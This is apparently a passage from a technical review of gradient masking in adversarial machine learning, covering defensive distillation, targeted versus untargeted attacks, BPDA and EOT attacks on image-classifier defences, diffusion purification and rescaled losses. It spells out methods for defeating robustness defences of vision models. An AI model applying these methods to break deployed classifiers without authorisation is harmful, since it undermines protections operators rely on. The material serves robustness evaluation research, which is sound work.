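
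### Ross and Doshi-Velez on three datasets

Ross and Doshi-Velez distilled networks at $T = 50$ on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset they compared four networks: an undefended one, a distilled one, one trained on adversarial examples, and one trained with their own defence, which penalises large input gradients. They built adversarial examples against each network and tested them on all four.

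This design exposed the problem with FGSM. On MNIST and notMNIST, the examples built against the distilled network failed to fool any of the networks, including the undefended one. A strong defence could explain the failure on the distilled network, but not on the undefended one. The examples failed because the underflow described earlier had left most of them identical to the original pictures.

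On SVHN, FGSM did produce working examples from the distilled network. Ross and Doshi-Velez do not explain the exception. House numbers are harder to read than MNIST digits, and a crop often includes parts of neighbouring digits. The network was therefore probably less confident on many pictures, which would have kept its gradients large enough to store.

The distilled networks' gradients returned on all three datasets when TGSM targeted the next class up. These networks became about as vulnerable as the others, and adversarial examples built from them also fooled other networks. The recovered gradients therefore pointed towards weaknesses that the networks shared, and were not just a by-product of one network's enlarged logits.

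Their measurements also show that the average size of a gradient is a poor test for masking. On the distilled network, the gradient for the true label vanished for most pictures, but its average size over all pictures was the highest of any network because a few pictures had enormous gradients. This follows from the formula for cross-entropy. When a network confidently misclassifies a picture, the multiplier $1 - q_y$ is close to 1, and distillation has made the logits respond more steeply to the pixels. Counting the pictures whose gradient is zero would be a better test.

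Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested whether successful targeted attacks made pictures look like the target digit to people. They showed 11 people digits altered by JSMA and house numbers altered by an iterated version of TGSM, all of which the attacked network had labelled as the target. For pictures made against distilled networks, the participants chose the target as the most plausible label for none of the digits and 1.7% of the house numbers.

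### Katzir and Elovici on two digits

Katzir and Elovici picked two of the ten digits at random and trained a small network to tell them apart, with and without distillation at $T = 30$. With two classes, they could plot each picture as a point whose coordinates were its two logits. The network's prediction changes when a point crosses the diagonal, where the two logits are equal.

On the ordinary network, all the attacks Katzir and Elovici tried moved most points across the diagonal. Distillation made the logits about 15 times as large, which placed the points much further from the diagonal. Most points were still on the correct side after FGSM and its iterated version, but TGSM, its iterated version and the Carlini–Wagner attack all moved the points across. Katzir and Elovici show this in charts and give no success rates, so the difference is clear but its exact size is unknown.

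They concluded that distillation stops untargeted attacks but not targeted ones. However, in their own results, distillation stopped JSMA, which is a targeted attack.

### Why JSMA failed

Katzir and Elovici blame the half of JSMA that lowers the true class, whose gradient distillation removes, and not the half that raises the target. JSMA's formula, however, does not divide the work in this way. For each pair of pixels, the attack computes $\alpha$, the rate at which changing both pixels raises the target's score, and $\beta$, the rate at which it raises the scores of all other classes together. It considers only pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, and picks the pair with the largest value of $-\alpha\beta$. In the tests of distillation, the scores were the softmax probabilities. These always sum to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose:

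$$\beta = -\alpha, \qquad -\alpha\beta = \alpha^2$$

The attack therefore picks the pair that raises the target's probability fastest, and it has no separate untargeted part that could fail on its own. It fails because the slope of that probability is tiny. TGSM avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the probability.

The same identity clarifies why Carlini and Wagner's adapted version worked. They ranked each pixel $p$ by

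$$2\,\frac{\partial q_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial q_j}{\partial x_p}$$

with the probabilities computed from the divided logits. The sum is always zero, so this ranking also picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Choosing one pixel at a time makes little difference either, since the best pair consists of the two best single pixels. The attack that succeeded on 0.45% of attempts and the one that succeeded on 96.4% therefore had the same goal and nearly the same rule for choosing pixels. The main difference was the size of the logits that went into softmax.

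JSMA sometimes succeeds against distilled networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the CleverHans version on a distilled digit classifier and show a 0 and a 1 that it altered so that the network classified them as each of the other digits. They let the attack change up to 25% of the pixels and had trained the network for only four passes through the data. The brief training may have left the logits smaller, so that the probabilities still had usable gradients.

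### An untargeted goal without the untargeted loss

Katzir and Elovici's claim that distillation "can provide complete protection against non-targeted attacks" is roughly right for attacks that follow the cross-entropy of the true label in 32-bit arithmetic, although the SVHN result is an exception even there. The claim is wrong for attackers who will accept any wrong label. In the two-digit experiment, every picture that TGSM pushed across the diagonal received a wrong label, which is all an untargeted attacker needs.

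Carlini and Wagner's results for the easiest target, which also meet an untargeted goal, show the same thing with ten classes. Their attack always succeeded on distilled networks, with an average $L_2$ change of 1.7 for digits and 0.36 for CIFAR-10. An attacker can also avoid choosing a target by following the class logits directly, as in the SecML-Torch tutorial described earlier.

An attacker can also get round the defence without using the distilled network's gradient. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and their co-authors queried a distilled digit classifier for labels, trained an ordinary substitute network on those labels, and computed untargeted FGSM examples on the substitute. They tested classifiers distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled classifiers, but the examples from the substitute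 fooled them at every temperature.

Carlini and Wagner also transferred examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one. They changed each image until the target class's logit exceeded every other logit by a chosen margin, $\kappa$, on the ordinary network. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all examples transferred once $\kappa$ reached 20. Transfer to a network distilled at $T = 100$ reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

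Katzir and Elovici argue that the examples transfer because distillation only increases a network's confidence in the label it would have given anyway, so a picture that fools the ordinary network will probably fool the distilled one. This explains why the examples transferred, but not why they needed a larger lead. Retraining may also move the boundaries between classes somewhat, so pictures just beyond a boundary on one network may fall short of it on the other.

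In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the method's inventors Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that both transferred examples and optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's evade the original defence. It destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need but does not reduce the model's error. They propose a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times with some neurons randomly switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, attacks computed on the new network and attacks transferred to it were about equally successful, so it showed less sign of masking. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement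 Learning* (2025), still describes the original defence as insufficient unless it is combined with others.

### The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack

Katzir and Elovici support their conclusion with the claim that the Carlini–Wagner attack "does not have a non-targeted variant". If that were true, its success would be another case of a targeted attack beating distillation. But Carlini and Wagner report untargeted results for all three of their attacks on ImageNet, with 100% success, although their paper concentrates on targeted attacks. Their published code for the $L_0$ attack, *l0 attack*, has a switch that sets whether the attack aims for one specific class or should "just be wrong". *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes the attack in both forms.

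The untargeted form replaces the targeted objective with

$$\big(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k\big)^+$$

which is the margin loss with its sign reversed, cut off at zero once the attack succeeds. Distillation cannot make its gradient at the logits vanish before then. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted objectives are both $(z_y - z_t)^+$. In the two-digit experiment, the Carlini–Wagner attack would therefore have taken exactly the same steps in either form, and its success there cannot have depended on having a target.

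## Whether a network that can be trained always leaves a targeted gradient

Several kinds of gradient masking stop both targeted and untargeted attacks in networks that train well. This contradicts Katzir and Elovici, who generalise from their distillation experiments that nobody can block white-box targeted attacks on a network without destroying its ability to learn. The journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), repeats the claim and calls the tradeoff impossible. If they were right, a targeted attack would expose gradient masking in any trained network.

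### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The order of the classes in the output is arbitrary. A digit classifier would train just as well if the outputs for 3 and 5 changed places.
2. The loss is zero when the network predicts the correct label and grows with the error.
3. Training starts from random weights. To finish in a reasonable time, it needs a large gradient when the error is large and a small one when the error is small.
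4. A targeted attack computes the loss as if $t$ were the true label. This resembles reordering the classes and starting to retrain, so the loss and its gradient are large.
5. Targeted attacks therefore use the same gradient as training, and a defence that removes it also stops the network from learning.

Step 4 is correct at the logits, where, as shown earlier, the target's entry in the gradient stays large until the attack succeeds. But this is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, so it doesn't depend on the network's ability to learn. The argument also requires that the gradient not vanish before it reaches the pixels.

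### Weights and pixels

Training changes the weights $W$, while an attack changes the picture $x$. The two gradients share only one factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

A network can have large derivatives with respect to its weights even when its derivatives with respect to the input are zero. In Goodfellow's staircase example, the weights after the rounding step train as usual, although the derivatives with respect to the pixels are zero.

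The comparison with reordered classes also doesn't show that a trainable network always leaves a targeted gradient. If the labels 3 and 5 are swapped, a trained network only has to swap two rows of weights in its last layer. If that layer computes the logits from a list of features $h$, the gradient for its weights is $(q - p)h^\top$. This gradient depends on the values of the features but not on their derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the network could relearn the labels even if all those derivatives were zero.

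A weaker version of the claim holds for ordinary networks. Suppose the first layer computes $a = Wx$ from the pixels $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$. The gradient for the layer's weights is $g x^\top$, and the gradient for the pixels is $W^\top g$. If training on a picture with label $t$ would change the first layer, $g$ is nonzero. The pixel gradient is then also nonzero, provided that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. So if training can change a network's first layer, the targeted gradient is normally nonzero, but it isn't guaranteed to point towards an adversarial example.

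### After training

A network needs usable gradients during training, but an attacker targets the finished network, which its owner can alter after training. Defensive distillation does this by resetting the temperature. Katzir and Elovici themselves end by suggesting that researchers look for ways to train a network and then impede its ability to learn without harming its accuracy, which would be pointless if a trained network always had to leave a targeted gradient.

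However, a white-box attacker who knows how the owner altered the network can undo the alteration, compute gradients on the trainable version to make adversarial pictures, and use those pictures against the deployed network. This depends on the alteration leaving the labels mostly unchanged.

### A large gradient and a distant boundary

Even a large gradient that points in the right direction may not lead to an adversarial example within the budget. Suppose a linear network has two classes, the target's logit is 20 below the true one, and the absolute values of this gap's slopes with respect to the pixels sum to 40. Reaching the target then needs an $L_\infty$ change of 20/40, or 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, the best possible attack narrows the gap by 12, which leaves the target's logit 8 below the true one. The target's entry in the gradient is still about −1 at that point, so the attack fails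 because the boundary is too far away, not because the gradient is masked.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it, is meant to push the decision boundary away. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a network must lose the ability to learn in order to block attacks, because the defence is itself a form of training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with a budget of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels. The network kept 47% accuracy, and they found no sign that it masked its gradients. Durgule found that PGD still raises the loss of adversarially trained networks step by step, but much more slowly than it does for an ordinary network.

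Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked three adversarially trained networks with PGD and with a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from changes in the output. Accuracy was 42%, 53% and 52% under PGD, and 53%, 62% and 65% under the version with estimated gradients. PGD was the stronger attack on all three networks, whereas gradient masking would be expected to make it the weaker one. The comparison is rough because the version with estimated gradients ran fewer steps.

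Adversarial training doesn't rule out gradient masking. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a popular variant, masked gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term (reported in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri's 2026 review of how researchers evaluate robustness).

### Masking that a new target leaves in place

When the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels are zero, wrong or too noisy, the gradient for every label is degraded, because each contains those derivatives as a factor. Athalye and colleagues sort such cases into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because a step has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computation. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on at least one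 of these. The table shows one defence of each type, with the accuracy under attack that its designers reported and the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Type of gradient | Reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

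Thermometer encoding has no useful derivative because it replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the slope is zero. The network behind the encoding still trains normally, which contradicts step 5 of the trainability argument.

Athalye and colleagues got past the encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. For a step $g$ that changes the picture only slightly, such as JPEG compression, the identity will do:

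$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 1% at half the budget in the table. They also attacked a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training on examples from the designers' own, weaker attack. The designers had reported 80% accuracy for this version, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

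A valid test of such a defence therefore needs a smooth replacement that resembles the real step, and it should use the replacement only to compute the gradient. Using the replacement in the forward pass too was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attack also needs more steps than usual, because each one is slightly inaccurate. If a smooth copy of the whole network exists, the attacker can craft examples on that copy and transfer them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this for heavily quantized networks. Their rounded arithmetic has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker takes gradients from the full-precision originals.

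**Randomness at test time.** The ImageNet defence in the table resizes each picture to a random size and pads it at a random position before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position may be wrong for the next. If the average slope at a pixel is 1, and the random choices add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single gradient has the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging ten gradients gives the right sign 85% of the time, and averaging a hundred gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

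This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The defence's designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new random sizes and positions at every step. Their attack reached its target on every picture, even though they counted a success only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

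Stochastic activation pruning, another random defence, switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with only one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues first fixed its exploding gradients, which came from dividing by numbers close to zero. They then averaged ten gradients per step, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Testing a random defence therefore requires enough draws per step to get a stable gradient direction, and repeated runs of the finished adversarial example to decide whether it works.

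Some defences make the computation very deep by passing the picture through a long loop before classifying it. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural pictures look like, to move the input towards a more probable picture. Backpropagation through such a loop multiplies together one derivative per round. If each round halves the gradient, 100 rounds leave about $10^{-30}$ of it, which a sign attack can still use, but 200 rounds leave about $10^{-60}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. If each round instead multiplies the gradient by 1.5, 100 rounds increase it by a factor of about $4\times10^{17}$.

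PixelDefend's designers considered an attack through the whole loop impractical for this reason. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by using BPDA. Another way to avoid it is to write the picture as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, and to search over $z$. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial digits that the model could produce exactly, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly and did alter them. A BPDA attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time, so its imprecision gave it some protection. A test of this type needs either a way to get the gradient without going through the loop or an exact gradient through the loop that someone has checked.

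A misleading loss surface can also mask gradients, even in a deterministic, shallow and fully differentiable network. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this masking in a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained it on one-step adversarial examples with a large random start and used label smoothing, which sets the training target for the true class below full confidence. Twenty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% without smoothing, but only to about 75% with strong smoothing. When they trained on ten-step examples instead, most of the masking disappeared.

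This network has the opposite problem from a distilled one. The strongest smoothing set the desired probabilities to 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the other nine. A network that matched these values would have an untargeted gradient of −0.75 at the true logit, so there is no loss saturation that a new attack target could fix. The problem must be in how the logits respond to the pixels.

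Smoothed labels can give a confident network larger gradients in training, although Naseer and colleagues explain the masking with a proposition that such labels always give smaller ones. If the true class has a probability of 0.99, its gradient entry is −0.01 with the ordinary label and 0.74 with the smoothed one. Their experiment doesn't depend on the proposition, but the cause of the masking is less clear than they suggest. They also warn that the usual checks may miss this kind of masking. Their own attack takes its direction partly from a second network without masking. In general, a test needs either information beyond the defended network's own gradients or an attack that uses no gradients.

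### Squashing the logits

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) respond to Katzir and Elovici in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*. They accept that an ordinary classifier cannot hide its targeted gradient and still learn, and they propose a different last layer that is meant to hide both the targeted and untargeted gradients. Each logit $z_k$ passes through a function that flattens out at both ends, either sigmoid (0 to 1) or tanh (−1 to 1), before softmax. During training, they divide the logits by a temperature of 20 or 50 before applying this function. They remove the temperature after training, as in distillation.

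With $\hat z_k = \tanh z_k$, the gradient at the logits becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (q_k - p_k)\,(1 - \hat z_k^2)$$

Training pushes $\hat z_k$ towards 1 for the true class and −1 for the others, so the new factor $1 - \hat z_k^2$ is close to zero for every class, whichever label the attacker uses. The design moves the flat region from the loss to the layer just before it. The softmax is far from saturated, because with ten classes and tanh the network can't give any class a probability above 0.45, which leaves $q_y - p_y$ at least 0.55 in size.

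The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3 brightness levels, or a roughly equivalent $L_2$ budget for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The targeted attack always aimed at the car class.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated, untargeted | 93.5% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Iterated, targeted | 57.4% | 57.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

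The new networks classified 82.4% and 80.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary one. So Tuna and colleagues trained networks whose deployed versions give targeted attacks almost no gradient to follow, which refutes the trainability argument as Katzir and Elovici state it.

The networks may not be robust. Doubling the budget raised the success of the untargeted attack on the tanh network only from 0.95% to 1.14%, and Athalye and colleagues list such slow growth as a sign of gradient masking. Tuna and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights but uses the model "as it is", and they report no attack on the values before the activation.

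Such an attack only needs to delete the activation and follow the logit difference $z_t - z_y$, whose gradient at the logits does not depend on how saturated the activation is. Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so the class with the highest $\hat z_k$ also has the highest $z_k$. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally works because it uses the logits, but here it presumably received the squashed values as its logits and so lost its gradient.

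Restoring the training temperature should also work, because the network needed a usable gradient to learn, and an attacker who has the weights can return to the setting that provided it. For example, if the true logit is 100 and the training temperature was 50, the factor $1 - \hat z_y^2$ is 0.07 at the training temperature and about $5\times10^{-87}$ without it.

In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 9. If the attack raises the target's logit to 15 while the true logit is still 12, the deployed network therefore scores the two classes equally. The attacker has to continue until the true logit has dropped out of the flat region, and has to check the result on the deployed network. Deleting the activation certainly restores the gradient at the logits. The attack will then probably succeed within the budget, because nothing in this training pushes adversarial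 examples further from the original inputs.

### A front end with working derivatives

In the defence that Boytsov and colleagues studied, a small denoising network sits in front of a trained classifier whose weights are frozen. A skip connection carries the image around the denoiser's layers and adds it back at the end, a design that normally helps gradients flow. The defence has no flat activation, rounding or randomness. They trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

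An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10 had 91% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under PGD limited to changes of 8 brightness levels. With the front end, accuracy was still 91% on unaltered pictures and was 88% under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks, reduced accuracy to 75%, but Square, an attack in the same package that uses random search instead of gradients, reduced it to 1%. PGD reduced it to 0% once Boytsov and colleagues skipped the front end when computing the gradient.

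Changing the target made almost no difference. In a further test on 500 pictures, a front end was added to a classifier that had received some adversarial training. The combined model classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 92.6%, and adding AutoAttack's targeted PGD reduced it to 92.4%, a difference of one picture. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier without the front end reduced the combined model's accuracy to 15.2%. The targeted loss must have had a full-size gradient at the logits throughout, so the targeted attack failed because of the derivatives between the logits and the pixels.

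Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults but do not fully explain how the front end misleads the attacks. They show that its output is close to its input, but two functions with similar values can have very different slopes. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. An attack that follows this slope often goes the wrong way. Treating the function as plain $x$ avoids this problem. Training against PGD favours anything that makes PGD fail, and slopes of this kind are easier to learn than real robustness.

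The masking arises in training, so inspecting the architecture would give no reason to suspect it. Adding randomness can also make an evaluation overstate robustness. When Boytsov and colleagues picked one of three such models at random for each prediction, an AutoAttack evaluation that included Square left 90.8% accuracy, while transferred adversarial examples left only 18.2%.

### Purification with diffusion models

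Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A purification defence uses one to clean its input. It adds random noise meant to hide the attacker's changes, then removes the noise and classifies the result. This process is random and involves a long loop, and backpropagating through it takes so much memory that testers have often approximated the gradient. The originally reported robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known version, was 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

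DiffPure's designers computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but is only as accurate as the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead backpropagated directly through a shorter purification with fewer steps. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) computed the gradient through the full process and found errors in every earlier program that had attempted this. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the older and the improved gradients. GDMP is a second purification defence, which uses the original input to guide the cleaning.

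| Test | Defence | Older gradient | Improved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | DiffPure | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | GDMP | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten purifications | DiffPure | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten purifications | GDMP | 31.1% | 7.0% |

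Some of the errors were simple. A standard library rounds the time points of the purification, so a program that doesn't account for the rounding runs the denoiser at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Many tests also averaged too few random draws, a fault that *ADBM* (2024) had already found in earlier attacks on DiffPure. A targeted loss would not have corrected any of these errors, because none of the repairs depends on which label the loss uses.

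BPDA with the identity worked well on JPEG compression but works poorly on diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that blurring and JPEG compression barely change unaltered pictures, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so the identity is a poor approximation of them. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA, but only 46.8% under their own attack.

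The largest drop was for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which the usual software does not compute by default. Without them, the program has no path from the loss back to the input. Kassis and colleagues added the missing path, and the figure fell from the reported 92.67% to 2.73%.

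That comparison exaggerates the effect of the gradient, because the scoring changed too. Under the scoring that gave 2.73%, a picture counts as broken if any of 128 random purifications leads to a wrong label. If each purification had a 3% chance of failing, independently of the rest, at least one of the 128 would fail 98% of the time. When the majority of the 128 answers decided the label, accuracy was 25.78%, which is still far below the original claim but is a fairer estimate for a system that can run many purifications and take the majority answer. The worst-of-ten rows of the table use the same scoring for both results, so the drop of 20 points for DiffPure comes from the gradients.

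Researchers still disagree about whether attacks should handle the randomness by averaging. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all purifications misleads the attack, which should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that the problem disappears once the gradients are correct. They reran both attacks with their own gradients, and the results under majority voting support them. The selective attack was better by three pictures out of 256 on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. On the worst of ten purifications, however, the selective attack left DiffPure with 10.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the gap is 18 pictures, and the selective attack is designed to find a single vulnerable purification.

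With voting, DiffPure kept 39% accuracy under attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to about 3% with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not drown out. Their attack's budget is set by a measure of visual similarity instead, so the result does not show that the 39% was due to gradient masking. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth changes reduce DiffPure-type purifiers to 0% accuracy and reports that its own purifier holds up much better. TARO's designers ran that test themselves, as DiffPure's and MimicDiffusion's designers did for their defences.

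## Repairing the untargeted loss instead of choosing a target

Unlike untargeted cross-entropy, targeted cross-entropy has a target class, and its gradient at the logits stays large until the attack succeeds, however confident the network is. If only the second difference matters against distilled networks, an untargeted loss that doesn't saturate should work just as well. The logits 200, 0 and −20, with class 1 as the true class, are a good test case because ordinary cross-entropy gives them a gradient of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

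### Computing the same gradient more carefully

One repair keeps cross-entropy and changes only the arithmetic. Standard programs calculate the true-class entry with the expression on the left. Barron and colleagues propose the one on the right, where $m$ is the true logit's lead over all the others together:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are equal, but a computer loses a tiny $e^{-m}$ to rounding when it adds it to 1. The right-hand side also has $e^{-m}$ in the numerator, where it isn't rounded away. For the logits 20, 0 and −2, using the right-hand side restores the missing entry of $-2.3\times10^{-9}$. For 200, 0 and −20, it changes nothing, because $e^{-200}$ is too small for a 32-bit number.

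Switching to 64-bit arithmetic restores only the wrong-class entries. The two repairs together give the exact gradient, but only if the whole backward pass also runs in 64-bit. The repairs stop working when the gap between the logits exceeds about 745, and a network distilled at a temperature of 100 can have a gap of 691.

Dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax avoids the tiny numbers. This keeps the logits in the same order, so a picture that fools the divided network also fools the original. With the test logits divided by 100, the gradient with respect to the divided logits is (−0.20, 0.11, 0.09).

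The right constant depends on the picture. Dividing the logits by 10 gives 20, 0 and −2, and the standard program still rounds the true-class entry of the gradient to zero. Dividing by 10,000 makes the three probabilities almost equal, so the attack raises both wrong classes equally, even if one is much further away. The training temperature is the natural choice for a distilled network, but there is no such guide for other networks.

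### Losses that set their own scale

The margin loss needs no constant because it doesn't use softmax. At the test logits its gradient is (−1, 1, 0), and would be the same if the logits were a thousand times larger.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, DLR, in 2020 as part of AutoAttack. It divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

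$$\mathrm{DLR}(x) = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged. A sign attack hardly needs that property, since multiplying the logits doesn't change the signs of the margin loss's slopes either. But the division does change the direction of the attack, because the denominator also depends on the picture. Until the attack succeeds, the loss equals

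$$-1 + \frac{z_{(2)} - z_{(3)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

An attack can raise the DLR loss just by widening the gap between the second and third classes' logits, without bringing either closer to the true class's logit. At the test logits, the gradient of DLR pushes the class 3 logit down almost as strongly as it pushes the class 2 logit up, and barely lowers the true class's logit.

The MIFPE loss ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), which Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu proposed in 2023, keeps cross-entropy and picks a new divisor for each picture at each step. The divisor is the gap between the top two logits, $\Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$, which the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. In 2025 Yu and colleagues added a factor $t^*$ to get T-MIFPE:

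$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = L\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad L_{\text{T-MIFPE}} = L\!\left(\frac{t^* z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

Here $L$ is cross-entropy, written as a function of the logits. Before the attack succeeds, $t^*$ is the value of $t$ that maximises $t\,(1 - q_{(1)})$, where $q_{(1)}$ is the top probability after scaling. This choice minimises their bound on the relative rounding error. Since $q_{(1)}$ depends on $t$, the program has to find $t^*$ numerically. For the test logits, $t^*$ is about 1.40.

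The table shows the direction each loss gives at the test logits, scaled so that the largest entry has size 1.

| Loss | Direction at logits 200, 0, −20 | What the repair removes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 32-bit | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing |
| Cross-entropy, 64-bit | (0, 1, $2\times10^{-9}$) | Underflow, up to a gap of about 745 |
| Rewritten cross-entropy, 32-bit | (0, 0, 0) | Loss of the true-class entry, up to a lead of about 88 |
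| Rewritten cross-entropy, 64-bit | (−1, 1, $2\times10^{-9}$) | Both, up to a gap of about 745 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 100 | (−1, 0.55, 0.45) | Both, if the constant suits the picture |
| Margin loss | (−1, 1, 0) | Both |
| DLR | (−0.09, 1, −0.91) | Both, and dependence on the logits' scale |
| MIFPE | (−1, 0.52, 0.48) | Both, and dependence on the logits' scale |
| T-MIFPE | (−1, 0.53, 0.47) | Both, and dependence on the logits' scale |

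MIFPE first raises both wrong classes about equally, then concentrates on the nearest one as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks. Its early direction differs from that of exact cross-entropy, which almost ignores class 3. When the logits are 20, 19 and −2, class 3 gets less than a billionth of the upward push, and MIFPE follows practically the same direction as the margin loss.

### The repaired losses on the same networks

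Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 defended networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 networks. YOPO is a faster form of adversarial training, and MMA is a form meant to increase the distance to the nearest decision boundary. The last column gives the published result for AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks and uses at least 4,900 steps.

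| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| MMA | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

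The neural-level-sets network is the clearest case of saturation. MIFPE still uses cross-entropy with the true label, and rescaling the logits alone lowered accuracy by 39 points. AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks and takes far more steps, lowered it by less than half a point more.

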